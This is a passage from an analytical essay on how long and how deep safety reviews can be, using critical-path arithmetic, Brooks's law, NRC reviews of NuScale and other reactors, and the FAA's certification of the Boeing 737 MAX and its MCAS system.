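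The first line is the critical path, or longest chain, and takes 6 + 8 + 3 = 17 weeks. A one-week delay in the work on safety systems would delay the whole review by a week, but the flood study can run up to seven weeks late without changing the end date.

One person doing all five tasks would need 31 weeks. Two people could finish in 17 weeks if one follows the critical path while the other does the controls and then the flood study. A third person would save no time.

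The general rule is

T ≥ max(W/N, L)

where T is the duration, W the total work, N the number of equally able reviewers and L the length of the longest dependent chain. N reviewers can do at most N weeks of work in a week, so T is at least W/N. The steps in the chain can't overlap, so T is also at least L. Hiring more reviewers reduces only W/N. Once N is larger than W/L, which is about 1.8 in the example, the chain sets the limit.

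A well-run review with plenty of staff should take little longer than L. Suppose no reviewer sits idle while a task is ready to start. At any moment, either all N reviewers are busy, or someone is idle because every available task already has a reviewer. The first case can last for at most W/N in total. In the second case, the longest remaining chain is getting shorter, so this case can last for at most L in total. The review therefore takes at most W/N + L, and W/N is small when N is large.

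Computer designers meet the same problem when they divide a calculation among many processors. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, argued for improving single processors because the parts of a calculation that can't be divided limit what extra processors achieve. The formula known as Amdahl's law gives the speed-up from N processors as

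1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

where s is the share of the work that has to happen in sequence. Suppose that a review takes 40 months with its present team and that s is 0.1, so four of those months are sequential.

| Size of team | Speed-up | Duration in months |
|---|---|---|
| Present team | 1 | 40 |
| 10 times as large | 5.3 | 7.6 |
| 50 times as large | 8.5 | 4.7 |
| 100 times as large | 9.2 | 4.4 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 4 |

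The first tenfold increase in team size shortens the review by more than 32 months, and the next shortens it by about three. Even though 90% of the work can be divided perfectly, no team, however large, can finish in less than four months.

Amdahl's law is the more pessimistic of the two formulas because it assumes that all other work stops during the sequential part, whereas the bound allows overlap. With the same numbers and a team ten times as large, W/N and L are both four months, so the review might take four months instead of 7.6. Reviews are probably nearer to the bound, since staff can read about floods while they wait for a valve test.

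Both formulas treat the amount of work as fixed, but finding a flaw creates more work. They also treat the length of each step as fixed, though a better-prepared applicant might shorten it. Neither includes the extra work of organising a larger team. They also have no term for depth, although a manager could use extra reviewers to examine more instead of finishing sooner. In the example, a team ten times as large could do 9.1 times as much work in the same 40 months, with the same sequential steps.

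### What coordination costs

Brooks (1975) argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* that managers are wrong to treat people and months as interchangeable, because a project's cost depends on the number of people multiplied by the number of months, but its progress does not. People can divide up a wheat harvest without talking to each other, but software developers have to explain the project to newcomers and keep their parts consistent. Debugging is also sequential, because one error can hide another.

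The effort of training grows in proportion to the number of new people, but the number of possible two-person conversations grows faster. Among n people there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, since each person can pair with n − 1 others and this counts every pair twice. Five people make 10 pairs, and 50 people make 1,225.

Brooks gives the example of a job that should take three people four months, or 12 person-months. The first quarter of the work takes two months instead of one. Nine person-months remain, with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends a month training them. The other two complete two person-months of the planned work in that time, leaving seven, which is more than five people can do in the last month. The manager also has to divide the job again among five people and allow for more testing. Brooks concluded that the product would be as late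 as if nobody had joined.

Such cases led Brooks to the rule now known as Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He admitted that this was an outrageous oversimplification. *Brooks' Law Repealed?* (McConnell, 1999) reports that twenty years later he still thought it the best rough approximation to the truth. The law concerns people who join late, so it is a weaker argument against a review that has a large, trained team from the first day.

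Larger teams seem to get less from each member. *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) studied 201 open-source projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, with more than 100,000 developers in total, and found that individual output fell as teams grew. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025), which revisits that study, notes that the decline appeared for several measures of output and in two kinds of statistical model. However, *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes a study of GitHub projects with fewer than 20 contributors in which output grew faster than the team. Gote and colleagues showed that careless choices of projects and measures can produce such a result even when the true relationship is negative.

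Even a clear fall in output per person would not confirm Brooks's law. If each member of a team of ten does 70% of what a person does alone, the team still does the work of seven people. Gote and colleagues also counted anyone who had contributed code within a 42-week window as a team member. Large open-source projects attract many people who contribute once or twice, and these people lower the average without slowing anyone else.

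Managers can also avoid most of the 1,225 pairs. If they divide 50 reviewers into ten teams of five and only the team leaders talk across teams, there are 100 pairs within teams and 45 between leaders, or 145 in total. But reviewers then share some information poorly. The NRC had this problem when it spread its review of NuScale's reactor across divisions and branches. *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) found that reviewers did not always know how much their part mattered to the safety of the whole design, so some put in more effort than the risk justified. It recommended a smaller team with experts from several fields, which suggests that the agency's problem was not a shortage of reviewers.

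### How far software projects can be compressed

Software managers have wanted to buy time with staff for decades, and researchers have tried to measure the price. In the late 1970s, Putnam, in *Example of an Early Sizing, Cost and Schedule Estimate*, drew on his study of several hundred projects to propose

S = C × K^(1/3) × t^(4/3)

where S is the number of lines of code, C is a constant for the technology in use, K is the effort over the system's life and t is the development time in years. Solving for effort gives K = (S/C)³/t⁴. Effort therefore rises with the fourth power as time shrinks, and halving the time takes 16 times the effort.

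Putnam applied this to a planned system of 98,475 lines. Developing it in two years would take 23.59 person-years of effort. Developing it in 1.81 years, the shortest time he thought possible, would take 35.4 person-years, which is 50% more effort to save about ten weeks.

The 1.81 years come from a second rule, that K can't exceed 15t³ for a system of this type. The limit reflects how many major tasks past projects managed to do at once. Combining the two rules gives t⁷ = (S/C)³/15, and with Putnam's value of 10,040 for C, t is 1.81. Putnam therefore based his minimum on past projects, not on a list of tasks that had to follow one another, and better-organised projects might beat it.

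COCOMO II, a later cost model based on 161 industry projects, predicts a much smaller increase in effort from shortening a project than Putnam's formula does. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2005) explain in *Effect of Schedule Compression on Project Effort* that, in this model, a project takes 14% more effort if it is finished in 85% of the most efficient time, and 43% more if it is finished in 75%. If Putnam's formula held for schedules that short, the second project would take more than three times as much effort as it would at the most efficient pace.

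COCOMO II's scale stops at 75% of the nominal schedule, and some people treat that as a natural limit. Meyer (2019), in *A theorem of software engineering*, calls a 25% reduction the firm limit and cites studies and models that agree. He is more optimistic than Brooks about the first 25%. He thinks a competent manager can achieve it by adding people, and that Brooks's law mostly describes bad management.

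The records that Yang and colleagues examined don't support such a sharp limit. In 99 of the 161 projects, the people who supplied the data reported a normal schedule with no particular pressure. Yet 19 of these projects took less than 77% of the time the model estimated. Either many projects approach or fall below the supposed limit without anyone noticing, or the model estimates normal schedules poorly. Yang and colleagues thought that people often misjudged how compressed their schedules were. But a limit set at 75% of the normal time can't be more precise than the estimate of the normal time.

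Modellers also build some limits into their models as assumptions. One commercial model that Yang and colleagues describe treats any schedule shorter than its optimum as impossible. A column in Communications of the ACM explains that the commercial version of Putnam's model also rejects very short schedules, and that beliefs about what happens under such schedules are anecdotal.

Later studies only partly confirm the trade-off between time and effort. Jeffery (1987), in *Time-Sensitive Cost Models in the Commercial MIS Environment*, found that changes in elapsed time did not consistently affect effort in business information systems. QSM, the company that sells Putnam's model, compared small and large teams in its database. For a typical business system of 100,000 lines, a team of 32 used 178 person-months and a team of four used 24.5, but the larger team finished only about a week sooner.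 If Putnam's formula explained the whole sevenfold difference in effort, the larger team's schedule should have been almost 40% shorter.

QSM attributes the small saving to defects, since the large teams created more than five times as many and then had to repair them. The comparison isn't an experiment, and managers may give large teams to projects already in trouble. In a separate analysis, QSM found that projects with large teams did not take notably longer than average, which is evidence against a literal reading of Brooks's law, although cost and quality did suffer.

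These studies make it doubtful that a tenfold increase in staff would cut a software schedule to a tenth. They are weaker evidence about reviews, because developers' work has to fit together, whereas two reviewers can read the same chapter separately. Larger inspection teams at Lucent also took no more days than smaller ones. The usual length of a regulator's review includes time spent in queues and waiting for replies to letters, so it is very different from the efficient schedule from which the 25% is measured. A better test is to look in an actual review for steps that depend on earlier ones.

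### Dependent steps in the NuScale review

Safety systems in most reactors need a reliable electricity supply, which NRC staff normally review in its own chapter. NuScale's design was the first that did not need electric power for safety. Verifying this depended on knowing how the reactor would behave in an accident, which other chapters covered. According to the NRC, the usual approach to the electric-power chapter would not have been effective until staff had finished the chapters on safety systems, instruments and controls, and both ordinary and severe accidents. Adding electrical engineers could not have removed that wait.

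The review of the emergency cooling valves involved a different kind of sequence. NuScale applied before completing the necessary tests of a device meant to keep these valves from opening at the wrong moment. Its tests during the review led to numerous design changes and further analysis, which NRC staff then had to examine. Each step needed the result of the one before. Even with more reviewers, the NRC could not have checked the final valve system at the start of the review, because it did not exist yet.

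The NRC tracked 29 "highly challenging issues" in the application, some of them caused by unfinished design work. NuScale also had not completed its piping design, and did the calculations while staff were reviewing the rest. In other cases, the staff's questions prompted changes. The agency spent many extra hours reviewing the new information and doing its own checks of it. A flaw can increase both terms in the bound, because repairing it adds work and lengthens the chain of steps that must follow one another.

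Work that seems independent can suffer when it is done in parallel. While NRC staff and NuScale were still trying to agree on the information about which accidents posed the greatest risk, other staff were reviewing other parts of the design. Those reviewers could make less use of the risk results to decide where to look. By not making them wait, the agency saved time but spent effort on less important matters.

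Staff also had to wait for written answers. The NRC had proposed that NuScale answer each request for additional information within 30 days, but NuScale asked for 60 so that it could give high-quality answers. It met the 60-day target about 70% of the time for the main application and about 80% for related technical reports. Many of the late answers concerned the highly challenging issues, which suggests that engineers were still resolving some of those issues. Some late answers kept the NRC from completing its draft findings on key chapters, such as those about the reactor's performance in accidents.

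The pattern of spending fits a review whose pace depended more on the order of its steps as it went on. The Nuclear Energy Institute expected NuScale's monthly bills to fall because the first year and a half of the 42-month schedule involved the most staff effort. In the remaining two years, a shortage of reviewers was less likely to slow the work. But this was an industry forecast made during the review, and the NRC had set the schedule at the beginning. A team may use all the time it is given, so the 42 months don't show how quickly NRC staff could have finished.

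### The arithmetic of review rounds

The NRC's *Kemmerer Power Station Unit 1 Construction Permit Application Review Schedule* (2024), a letter to the reactor company TerraPower, states when the agency expected to finish reviewing a plant in Wyoming. The schedule relied partly on TerraPower's commitment to answer a first round of formal questions within 30 days and any second round within 45.

An issue that needs both rounds can therefore spend 30 + 45 = 75 days with the applicant, or almost 11 weeks, excluding the reviewers' work. If staff take 14 days to write the first question, 14 to study the answer and write a follow-up, and 14 to check the second answer, the issue takes 117 days, or nearly 17 weeks. On NuScale's terms, with 60 days for each answer, the applicant's share alone would be 120 days.

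The applicant's response times for different questions can overlap. If staff send 100 questions on the same morning, all the first answers can arrive 30 days later, and the applicant's time for two rounds is still 75 days. The total grows when one question depends on the answer to another, or when staff think of a new question late in the review. The minimum time therefore depends more on the number of rounds in the longest exchange than on the total number of questions.

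The 75 days are also deadlines, so an applicant can answer sooner. If each answer and each of the three staff steps took five days, the same exchange would take 25 days. Whether five days is realistic depends on the question. An engineer who already has the calculation on file could send it the same day, but one who has to build and test a new part would need longer.

### Which waits have to stay

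One way to sort the waits is to imagine that the regulator has unlimited skilled staff and that the applicant immediately shares everything it knows. Any wait that would disappear under those conditions results from custom or limited resources.

| Wait | Reason for it | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 60 days for a routine answer | Agreement between regulator and applicant | More applicant staff, or direct access to working papers |
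| Management and legal review of a finished draft | Agency procedure | Earlier review, chapter by chapter |
| Electric-power chapter after the accident chapters | The conclusions depend on each other | A provisional start, with a risk of repeating the work |
| Follow-up question after a first answer | The answer determines the question | Faster answers, though the order stays the same |
| Check of a redesigned part | The new part does not exist yet | Faster design and testing by the applicant |

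The wait for answers to routine questions is the easiest to shorten, because one audit can replace several letters. The Nuclear Energy Institute notes that the NRC began to rely more on audits in 2015, partly to speed up its reviews. In the NuScale case, the NRC concluded that its staff had sometimes sent formal questions when it would have been better to start with an audit. The staff still needed formal answers for facts that their safety findings relied on, but they could have asked for fewer.

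Internal approvals can overlap with technical work too. The Kemmerer plan scheduled management, legal and advisory-committee review to start nine months before the final safety evaluation. For NuScale, the NRC involved managers earlier so they would be less likely to demand large changes at the end. Technical, legal and project staff edited drafts at the same time. The independent advisory committee needs the staff's work before it can start its review, but it can read one chapter while the staff write the next.

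A dependency between chapters is harder to avoid, though reviewers can work from a predicted result. In the invented five-task review, someone could start on electric power in the first week by assuming that the accident analysis will come out as the applicant predicts. If it does, the review ends after 14 weeks instead of 17. If it doesn't, the reviewer has to redo three weeks of work. Risking those extra staff-hours to finish sooner makes sense when surprises are rare. However, a reviewer who has already written a favourable conclusion may be slow to give it up.

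Applicants can also complete some steps before the review starts. If NuScale had finished testing its valves before it applied, the NRC's review would have had a shorter critical path. The whole project might have taken just as long, since the company would still have done the same tests and redesign.

Part of the minimum remains even after all these savings. If a test requires a valve to run for 1,000 hours, it takes about six weeks, and testing 50 valves at once won't show any sooner what happens in the last hour. Reviewers also can't ask a question until they have the answer that prompts it. Above all, the applicant can fix a flaw only after it is found, and must finish the fix before anyone can check it, whether that means redesigning a valve or retraining an AI model.

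The length of this remaining part depends on the product as well as the review process, so nobody can set it accurately in advance. Suppose the applicant needs four weeks to make each repair and reviewers need one week to check it. A product with no flaws adds no time, while one with three successive flaws, each visible only after the previous repair, adds 15 weeks. A four-week limit would not affect the first product, but it would expire before reviewers had checked even one repair to the second. They would then have to extend the review, refuse approval or accept a repair that nobody independent had examined.

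## The case for judging what was covered: the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA reviewed the Boeing 737 MAX for about five years and put 110,000 hours of work into it before approving the aircraft in March 2017, but the agency's certification engineers had never analysed the final version of a new flight-control function. By March 2019, two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people, after that function repeatedly pushed their noses down.

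People who judge a review by its coverage consider it deep only if independent experts examined the claims on which safety depended. Years or staff-hours spent on other claims don't make up for missing one of these. Nor does checking a high percentage of claims, because a team could check 99 minor claims and skip the only critical one. Supporters of this view therefore want to know who examined each critical claim, and whether those reviewers saw the version that went into service.

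### What MCAS did

Boeing applied to certify the MAX in January 2012, according to the FAA and the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020). The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) gives the date as 30 June 2012, which makes the review five months shorter. The FAA approved the aircraft on 8 March 2017. A Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later.

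The function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It lowers the nose when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, gets too high. The MAX has two sensors for this angle, but the original MCAS relied on only one at a time.

According to the FAA's (2020) summary of the aircraft's return to service, a false reading could cause MCAS to push the nose down. The pilot could correct this with a switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, and after five seconds it pushed the nose down again. Each push moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, however far it had already moved. After several pushes, pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column alone. The aircraft's safety therefore depended partly on the assumption that pilots would recognise the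 problem and respond correctly within seconds.

### Why FAA engineers did not assess the final version

Boeing told the FAA about MCAS early but in little detail. At a technical meeting in May 2012, MCAS took up two lines of text in 482 slides, according to Insurance Journal (2020). Boeing presented it as a modification of the 737's speed trim system, which already moved the stabiliser. According to The Columbian's account of the inspector general's 2020 timeline, Boeing officials chose this description at an internal meeting in June 2013 to avoid prompting the FAA to require more pilot training.

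Boeing's description of MCAS affected how closely the FAA examined it, because the agency relied on the manufacturer to identify significant changes from earlier models. Boeing did not identify MCAS as one of them. As a result, the FAA "did not focus on the system during certification reviews", according to the inspector general's final report (quoted in Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*).

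Boeing had designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, but later extended it to low speeds and gave it much more power to push the nose down. FAA pilots test-flying the MAX in the summer of 2016 knew about the change, but the FAA engineer who reviewed the system's safety assessment did not, nor did the FAA official who agreed to leave MCAS out of the flight manual. In briefings to other FAA staff, Boeing mentioned the change but played down its importance.

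Boeing's own analyses came closer to identifying the danger. One rated the failure of an angle-of-attack sensor as potentially catastrophic, but Boeing accepted the risk because it judged such a failure extremely unlikely. Another, which Boeing revised after making MCAS more powerful, found that a failure would be catastrophic if the pilot took more than 10 seconds to react. Boeing assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. According to The Columbian, the company sent neither analysis to the FAA.

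The formal safety assessments of MCAS that Boeing did share reached the FAA in November 2016 and January 2017, more than four years into the review. AIN (2020) reports that FAA managers told the inspector general it "isn't unusual" for such assessments to arrive near the end of a review. The assessment Boeing submitted also left out key assumptions about how pilots would react.

Meanwhile, the FAA was handing more of the approvals to Boeing. The work of showing that the MAX met the rules was divided among certification plans, and The Columbian reports how many plans the agency had delegated at three points. The other figures in the table are derived from those numbers.

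| Date | Plans delegated to Boeing | Plans the FAA kept |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2013 | 28 of 87 | 59 (68%) |
| About three years later | 79 of 91 | 12 (13%) |
| March 2017 | 91 of 91 | 0 |

Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told senators that MCAS was one of the subjects the agency had first kept for its own review (AIN, 2019). An agency can reasonably delegate review of a plan once its staff have settled the difficult questions, but the engineer who recommended delegating MCAS did not know how powerful the system had become.

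Congress had told the FAA to delegate more, so this was not one office's lapse. At a hearing recorded in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Oversight of the Federal Aviation Administration* (2021), Senator Jack Reed quoted a 2017 guide, written jointly by the agency and industry, on moving to "progressively less direct involvement of the FAA". By then about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the unit that acted on the agency's behalf. The FAA office that oversaw them had 47 staff, of whom 25 were engineers or technical project managers.

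The Department of Transportation OIG found that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure its members were adequately independent. Gates reports that the inspector general cited documented cases in which Boeing managers pressed for a finding of compliance without leaving enough time for a review. Those employees' hours may be included in a total of review effort, but they count towards coverage only if the employees were free to refuse a finding of compliance.

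FAA engineers began asking Boeing detailed questions about MCAS in January 2019, after the Lion Air crash. Several said this was the first time anyone had given them a full picture of how it worked. They also concluded that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood MCAS from the safety assessment, because the information in it was unclear and incomplete.

That conclusion is a reason not to measure depth by effort alone. Twice as many engineers reading the same assessment would have missed the same facts, because the assessment did not contain them. More hours would have helped only if someone had spent them on something else, such as questioning the test pilots or asking Boeing for its latest hazard analysis.

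### An aircraft that complied with the rules

Investigators disagreed about how badly the FAA had performed, but several found that it had followed its own process. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General was one of them, though it also found that weak guidance had contributed to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. A special committee appointed by the transportation secretary went further and judged the certification process effective overall, according to AVweb's *Committee Finds Proper Process Followed In MAX Certification*.

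Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure drew the opposite lesson in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). They blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, along with Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness. They argued that the regulatory system is broken if an aircraft model can comply with the rules and still have two crashes in five months. Only one party's staff wrote the report, but they drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews.

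The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, explained that an aircraft could meet the rules and still be unsafe because rules don't anticipate every situation, especially when complex systems interact. Because the MAX was a modified version of an approved aircraft, reviewers only had to consider the parts that had changed and the areas those changes affected. The panel found that this procedure worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their combined effects or how pilots would respond.

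Coverage therefore has to be measured against a list of safety claims, because a list of rules or systems is too coarse. The FAA points out that its experts tested the MAX's flight controls in the air, including MCAS, and it took part in 133 of the 297 certification test flights, according to Aviation Today (2019). An inspector with a checklist of systems could fairly have ticked the box for MCAS, but would have found it much harder to tick one for "pilots can keep control if a sensor fails and MCAS activates repeatedly".

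### FAA hours in the two reviews

Burleson (2019), the FAA's acting deputy administrator, testified to the Senate in *Statement of Carl E. Burleson* that FAA safety engineers and test pilots spent 110,000 hours on the original certification. The FAA's return-to-service summary gives more than 60,000 hours for the later review, which ended when the agency lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020.

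| | Original certification | Return to service |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar duration | About 62 months | More than 22 months |
| FAA hours | 110,000 | More than 60,000 |
| Average FAA hours per month | About 1,800 | About 2,700 |
| Subject | The whole modified aircraft | MCAS and related flight controls, pilot alerts, training and maintenance |
| Final findings on MCAS | Delegated to Boeing | Kept by the FAA |

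The grounding itself lasted 20 months. The agency's longer figure probably starts in January 2019, when its engineers began examining MCAS in detail. The two totals may also cover different kinds of staff, since the later one includes inspectors and technical support.

The FAA says the later review included the full-time work of more than 40 people. At 150 hours a month each, 40 people would work 132,000 hours in 22 months, which is more than double the published figure. Most of them probably worked on the review for only part of those months.

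Boeing's hours should be counted separately from the regulator's. Thomas (2020), in *Massive effort to re-certify 737 MAX*, reports 391,000 engineering and software hours for the return to service, apparently most of them Boeing's. Boeing's *Changes to the 737 MAX / Validation* mentions "hundreds of thousands of hours" by engineers, pilots and others from many organisations. Even in a review this closely watched, the regulator did a small share of the total work. FAA staff ran about 50 hours of their own flight and simulator tests and analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's.

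The original certification was the deeper of the two reviews by both duration and total effort, but it was clearly the shallower on MCAS. This is the best evidence in the MAX record for judging reviews by what they covered.

Someone who prefers to measure effort could answer that the comparison is unfair, because the original hours were spread over an entire aircraft. If the FAA had published the hours its engineers spent on MCAS alone, the number might have been alarmingly low. That is a good answer, but it abandons total hours as the measure. Dividing the hours by subject requires knowing which subjects matter, and that is most of what people who would judge a review by its coverage are asking for.

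Hindsight is a bigger problem for the comparison. By 2019 the crashes had already shown that MCAS could fail, so finding its flaws was no great test of the new review. But the reviewers also found a problem the crashes had not revealed, which is a fairer test. When Boeing and the FAA went through the whole safety analysis, they found an extremely unlikely flight-computer failure that pilots would have had to correct quickly. Boeing added a monitor that detects and stops the faulty commands. It also redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors, to activate only once each time the angle gets too high, and to leave pilots enough control to recover.

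The Joint Authorities Technical Review also had the advantage of hindsight, but its meetings took only about 4% as many staff-hours as the original certification. Its 28 members and chair met for a total of four weeks, which is about 4,600 staff-hours at 40 hours a week. The members also worked between meetings, and they cautioned that they had limited time and information. Even so, they traced how MCAS had gone from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive" and questioned whether poor communication had kept people from seeing the consequences.

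The FAA's decision to make the MCAS findings itself didn't guarantee independence either. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests during the later review. The tests measured how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure, which Boeing had misjudged in the original certification. As another safeguard, the FAA had a technical advisory board of experts from the Air Force, NASA and elsewhere, none of whom had worked on that certification. But if the committee's staff were right, the FAA's approval of those test results was weaker evidence of independent review than it appeared.

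### The MAX 7 and MAX 10

When the FAA approved the MAX 7, a smaller version, on 3 August 2026, it said that it had "performed or directly reviewed significant work" on flight controls and other novel or critical areas. In 2017, it had left every certification plan to Boeing. If the FAA's description is accurate, its coverage has improved, although "significant work" could mean anything from a sample of the critical claims to most of them.

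The FAA also had to wait for Boeing to finish its work. On 16 July 2026, Boeing reported in *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026) that flight testing of the MAX 7 was finished and 95% of the certification documents were complete. Boeing still had to submit the remaining documents and get final approval for a change to the engine anti-ice system. The FAA approved the aircraft 18 days later. It could not have finished in June, even with more reviewers, because Boeing had not yet given it everything it needed to decide.

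That summer, flight testing of the larger MAX 10 was far ahead of its safety analysis. Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026), published on 28 July, reports 976 flights, more than 2,060 flight hours and about 1,040 hours of ground tests. All the planned certification flights were done, but the system safety assessments, which examine how each system could fail and with what consequences, were only 32% complete. Flight hours would have made the work look nearly finished, although most of the analysis that should reveal a flaw like the one in the original MCAS was incomplete.

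Boeing has to submit 31 of these assessments for the MAX 10. According to Boeing's *The 737 MAX certification testing you don't see* (2026), they take its engineers tens of thousands of hours. One manager had seen an assessment that was 15,000 pages long, but these figures reflect Boeing's effort, not the FAA's.

The assessments cover more than before. Under the agreement that returned the MAX to service, Boeing promised to review and update them for key systems, including some that haven't changed since earlier models. For example, its engineers wrote an analysis from scratch for the computer that warns pilots of a stall. This answers part of the complaint that reviewers of a modified aircraft focused too narrowly on what was new.

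Comparing the two models also shows that test totals can mislead. The MAX 10 flew three times as many test hours as the MAX 7, which flew 686. But some of the MAX 10's flights tested the new anti-ice and angle-of-attack systems, which Boeing is introducing across the whole MAX family. Part of the evidence for the MAX 7's safety may therefore come from flights counted in the MAX 10's total.

Readers could distinguish review time from waiting time if public records showed when Boeing submitted each critical document, when the FAA replied, and when the FAA accepted the final version. Those records would also show whether Boeing changed anything after the FAA's last check.

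### Effort and risk at the NRC

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has also had trouble matching its effort to the risk. It knew how many hours its staff spent on NuScale's reactor, but it concluded in its own study of the review that "it is not evident that the agency could clearly tie" its allocation of resources to the risk or safety significance of each part of the design. Its tracking system did not closely connect the hours spent in each technical field with progress in that field, and the staff exceeded internal estimates before managers had properly dealt with the problem. For the last phases, managers made detailed estimates and compared them by hand with actual spending every two weeks.

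This is an unusually direct admission that a regulator's total hours are a poor guide to what it examined most carefully. It isn't evidence that the NRC missed a flaw. Hours wasted on minor matters don't harm safety if the major ones also get enough attention, and there are signs that some did. One of NuScale's design changes during the review concerned the possibility that boron, which absorbs neutrons, would move around after emergency cooling began and let the chain reaction restart. That change is a better indication of the review's depth than the number of hours.

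### Judging coverage before a failure

One objection to judging coverage is that it is hard to measure and easiest to judge after something has gone wrong. In 2016, MCAS was one item among thousands, and its name did not suggest that it could bring down an aircraft. It is easier to say now that FAA engineers should have examined it.

A partial solution is to give each claim a weight that reflects how much harm would follow if it were false. Weighted coverage is then

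C = Σ(wᵢ × cᵢ) / Σwᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of claim i, and cᵢ is 1 if someone independent examined the claim and 0 if nobody did. Suppose a product has nine minor claims with a weight of 1 and one critical claim with a weight of 11. Reviewers who check only the minor claims have covered 90% of the list, but their weighted coverage is 9/20, or 45%.

Weighted coverage is misleading if the weights are wrong. If the applicant mistakenly gives the critical claim a weight of 1, weighted coverage goes back up to 90%. Boeing made a similar mistake with the MAX. AIN reports that the company's safety analysis did not rate the system-level risks of MCAS as catastrophic, which is why its engineers let the function depend on a single sensor. A regulator who took the weights from that analysis would have repeated the mistake. Independent reviewers therefore have to question the list of claims and the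 weights as well as the claims themselves, and do so again when the design changes.

The MAX is also a single case that people study because it failed. The FAA delegated all 91 certification plans, and as far as anyone knows most of the resulting approvals were sound. Delegation in some form goes back to the 1920s. Burleson told the Senate that American airlines had suffered one passenger death in more than 90 million flights in the previous ten years. The Joint Authorities Technical Review did not oppose delegation in general. So a regulator can leave much of the checking to a manufacturer for a long time without disaster, and we can't tell from the MAX how much delegation raises the risk.

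But some of the gaps were visible before the first crash. In March 2017, an auditor with access to the FAA's records and staff could have found that the agency had kept none of the certification plans. The auditor could also have learned from the test pilots that MCAS had recently become more powerful, and from the engineers that they had not analysed it in detail. These findings would not have proved that MCAS was dangerous, but they would have been a good reason to delay approval until somebody had analysed it properly.

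This suggests that a regulator could publish some observable signs of coverage with each decision. The most useful would be a list of the critical claims that someone independent had checked, including the product version, the method used, and whether the checker read the applicant's calculation, redid it or ran a new test. The regulator could also state who did each check, whom they worked for and what expertise they had, and list the changes that resulted. The three MAX reviews look very different by these measures.

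| Sign | Original MAX (2017) | Return to service (2020) | MAX 7 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical claims checked | No detailed FAA analysis of the final MCAS | FAA findings on all MCAS-related design changes | FAA names subject areas but not individual claims |
| Who checked them | Boeing staff acting for the FAA had final approval | FAA staff and an outside board, with a dispute about the simulator tests | FAA staff did or directly reviewed "significant work" |
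| Changes | Boeing's late change made MCAS more powerful | New limits on MCAS and a monitor for the flight computers | Updated software and alerts, and a redesigned anti-ice system |

Regulators already have most of this information. Applicants would want to keep some technical details secret, but regulators could publish the list of claims and the names of the organisations that checked them without releasing the underlying designs.

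The changes need the most careful interpretation. They are good evidence that somebody understood the product well enough to find a problem, but a well-designed product should need few changes, and reviewers who want to look thorough could demand trivial ones. It also matters who found the problem, because only a problem that the reviewers found themselves is evidence of how likely they were to catch something the applicant had missed. The FAA lists the new anti-ice system among the improvements it required for the MAX 7, while Boeing says its own discovery of rare overheating conditions led to the redesign, and both can be true.

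## Nuclear reviews: months compared with staff-hours

The NRC bills applicants for its reviewers' time, so for many reactors there is a record of how long the review took and roughly how much work went into it. The two often don't rise and fall together, for reasons that differ from one reactor to the next, so it matters which one people quote.

### Years and costs of design certifications

The Nuclear Energy Institute's 2018 report lists the length and cost of seven design certification reviews, using data that the NRC's chairman sent to a senator in 2015. An NRC staff report from that year, *10 CFR Part 52 Application Reviews*, separately gives the number of months of safety review, excluding the initial check of the application and the rulemaking at the end.

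| Design | Years from application to certification | Cost in 2017 dollars | Months of safety review |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABWR | 9.6 | $32.1 million | 61 |
| System 80+ | 8.2 | $24.1 million | 39 |
| AP600 | 7.5 | $41.0 million | 69 |
| AP1000 and its amendment | 8.4 | $55.4 million | 70 (27 + 43) |
| ESBWR | 9.1 | $78.4 million | 63 |
| U.S. EPR | 7.2, then suspended | $90.6 million | Unfinished |
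| US-APWR | 7.3 by April 2015 | $94.8 million | Unfinished |

The ABWR and the ESBWR are both boiling-water reactors from General Electric and its successor company. The ESBWR review was half a year shorter than the ABWR review but took 2.4 times as many staff-hours. Someone who knew only the durations would have thought the two reviews were about equal.

A rank correlation measures whether the longest reviews were also the most expensive. It is 1 if the two orders match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The formula is

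ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of reviews and d is the difference between a review's rank by length and its rank by cost. Among the five completed reviews, the ABWR's was the longest but the second cheapest, so its d is 3. The squared differences add up to 16, and ρ is 1 − 96/120, or 0.2.

Five cases are too few to establish whether a review's length and cost are related. If they were unrelated, five reviews would still produce a correlation of 0.2 or more about 39% of the time. The result also depends on which periods count as part of a review. The institute's figure of 8.4 years for the AP1000 omits the 16 months between the design's first certification and the application to amend it. Including those months raises the correlation to 0.3.

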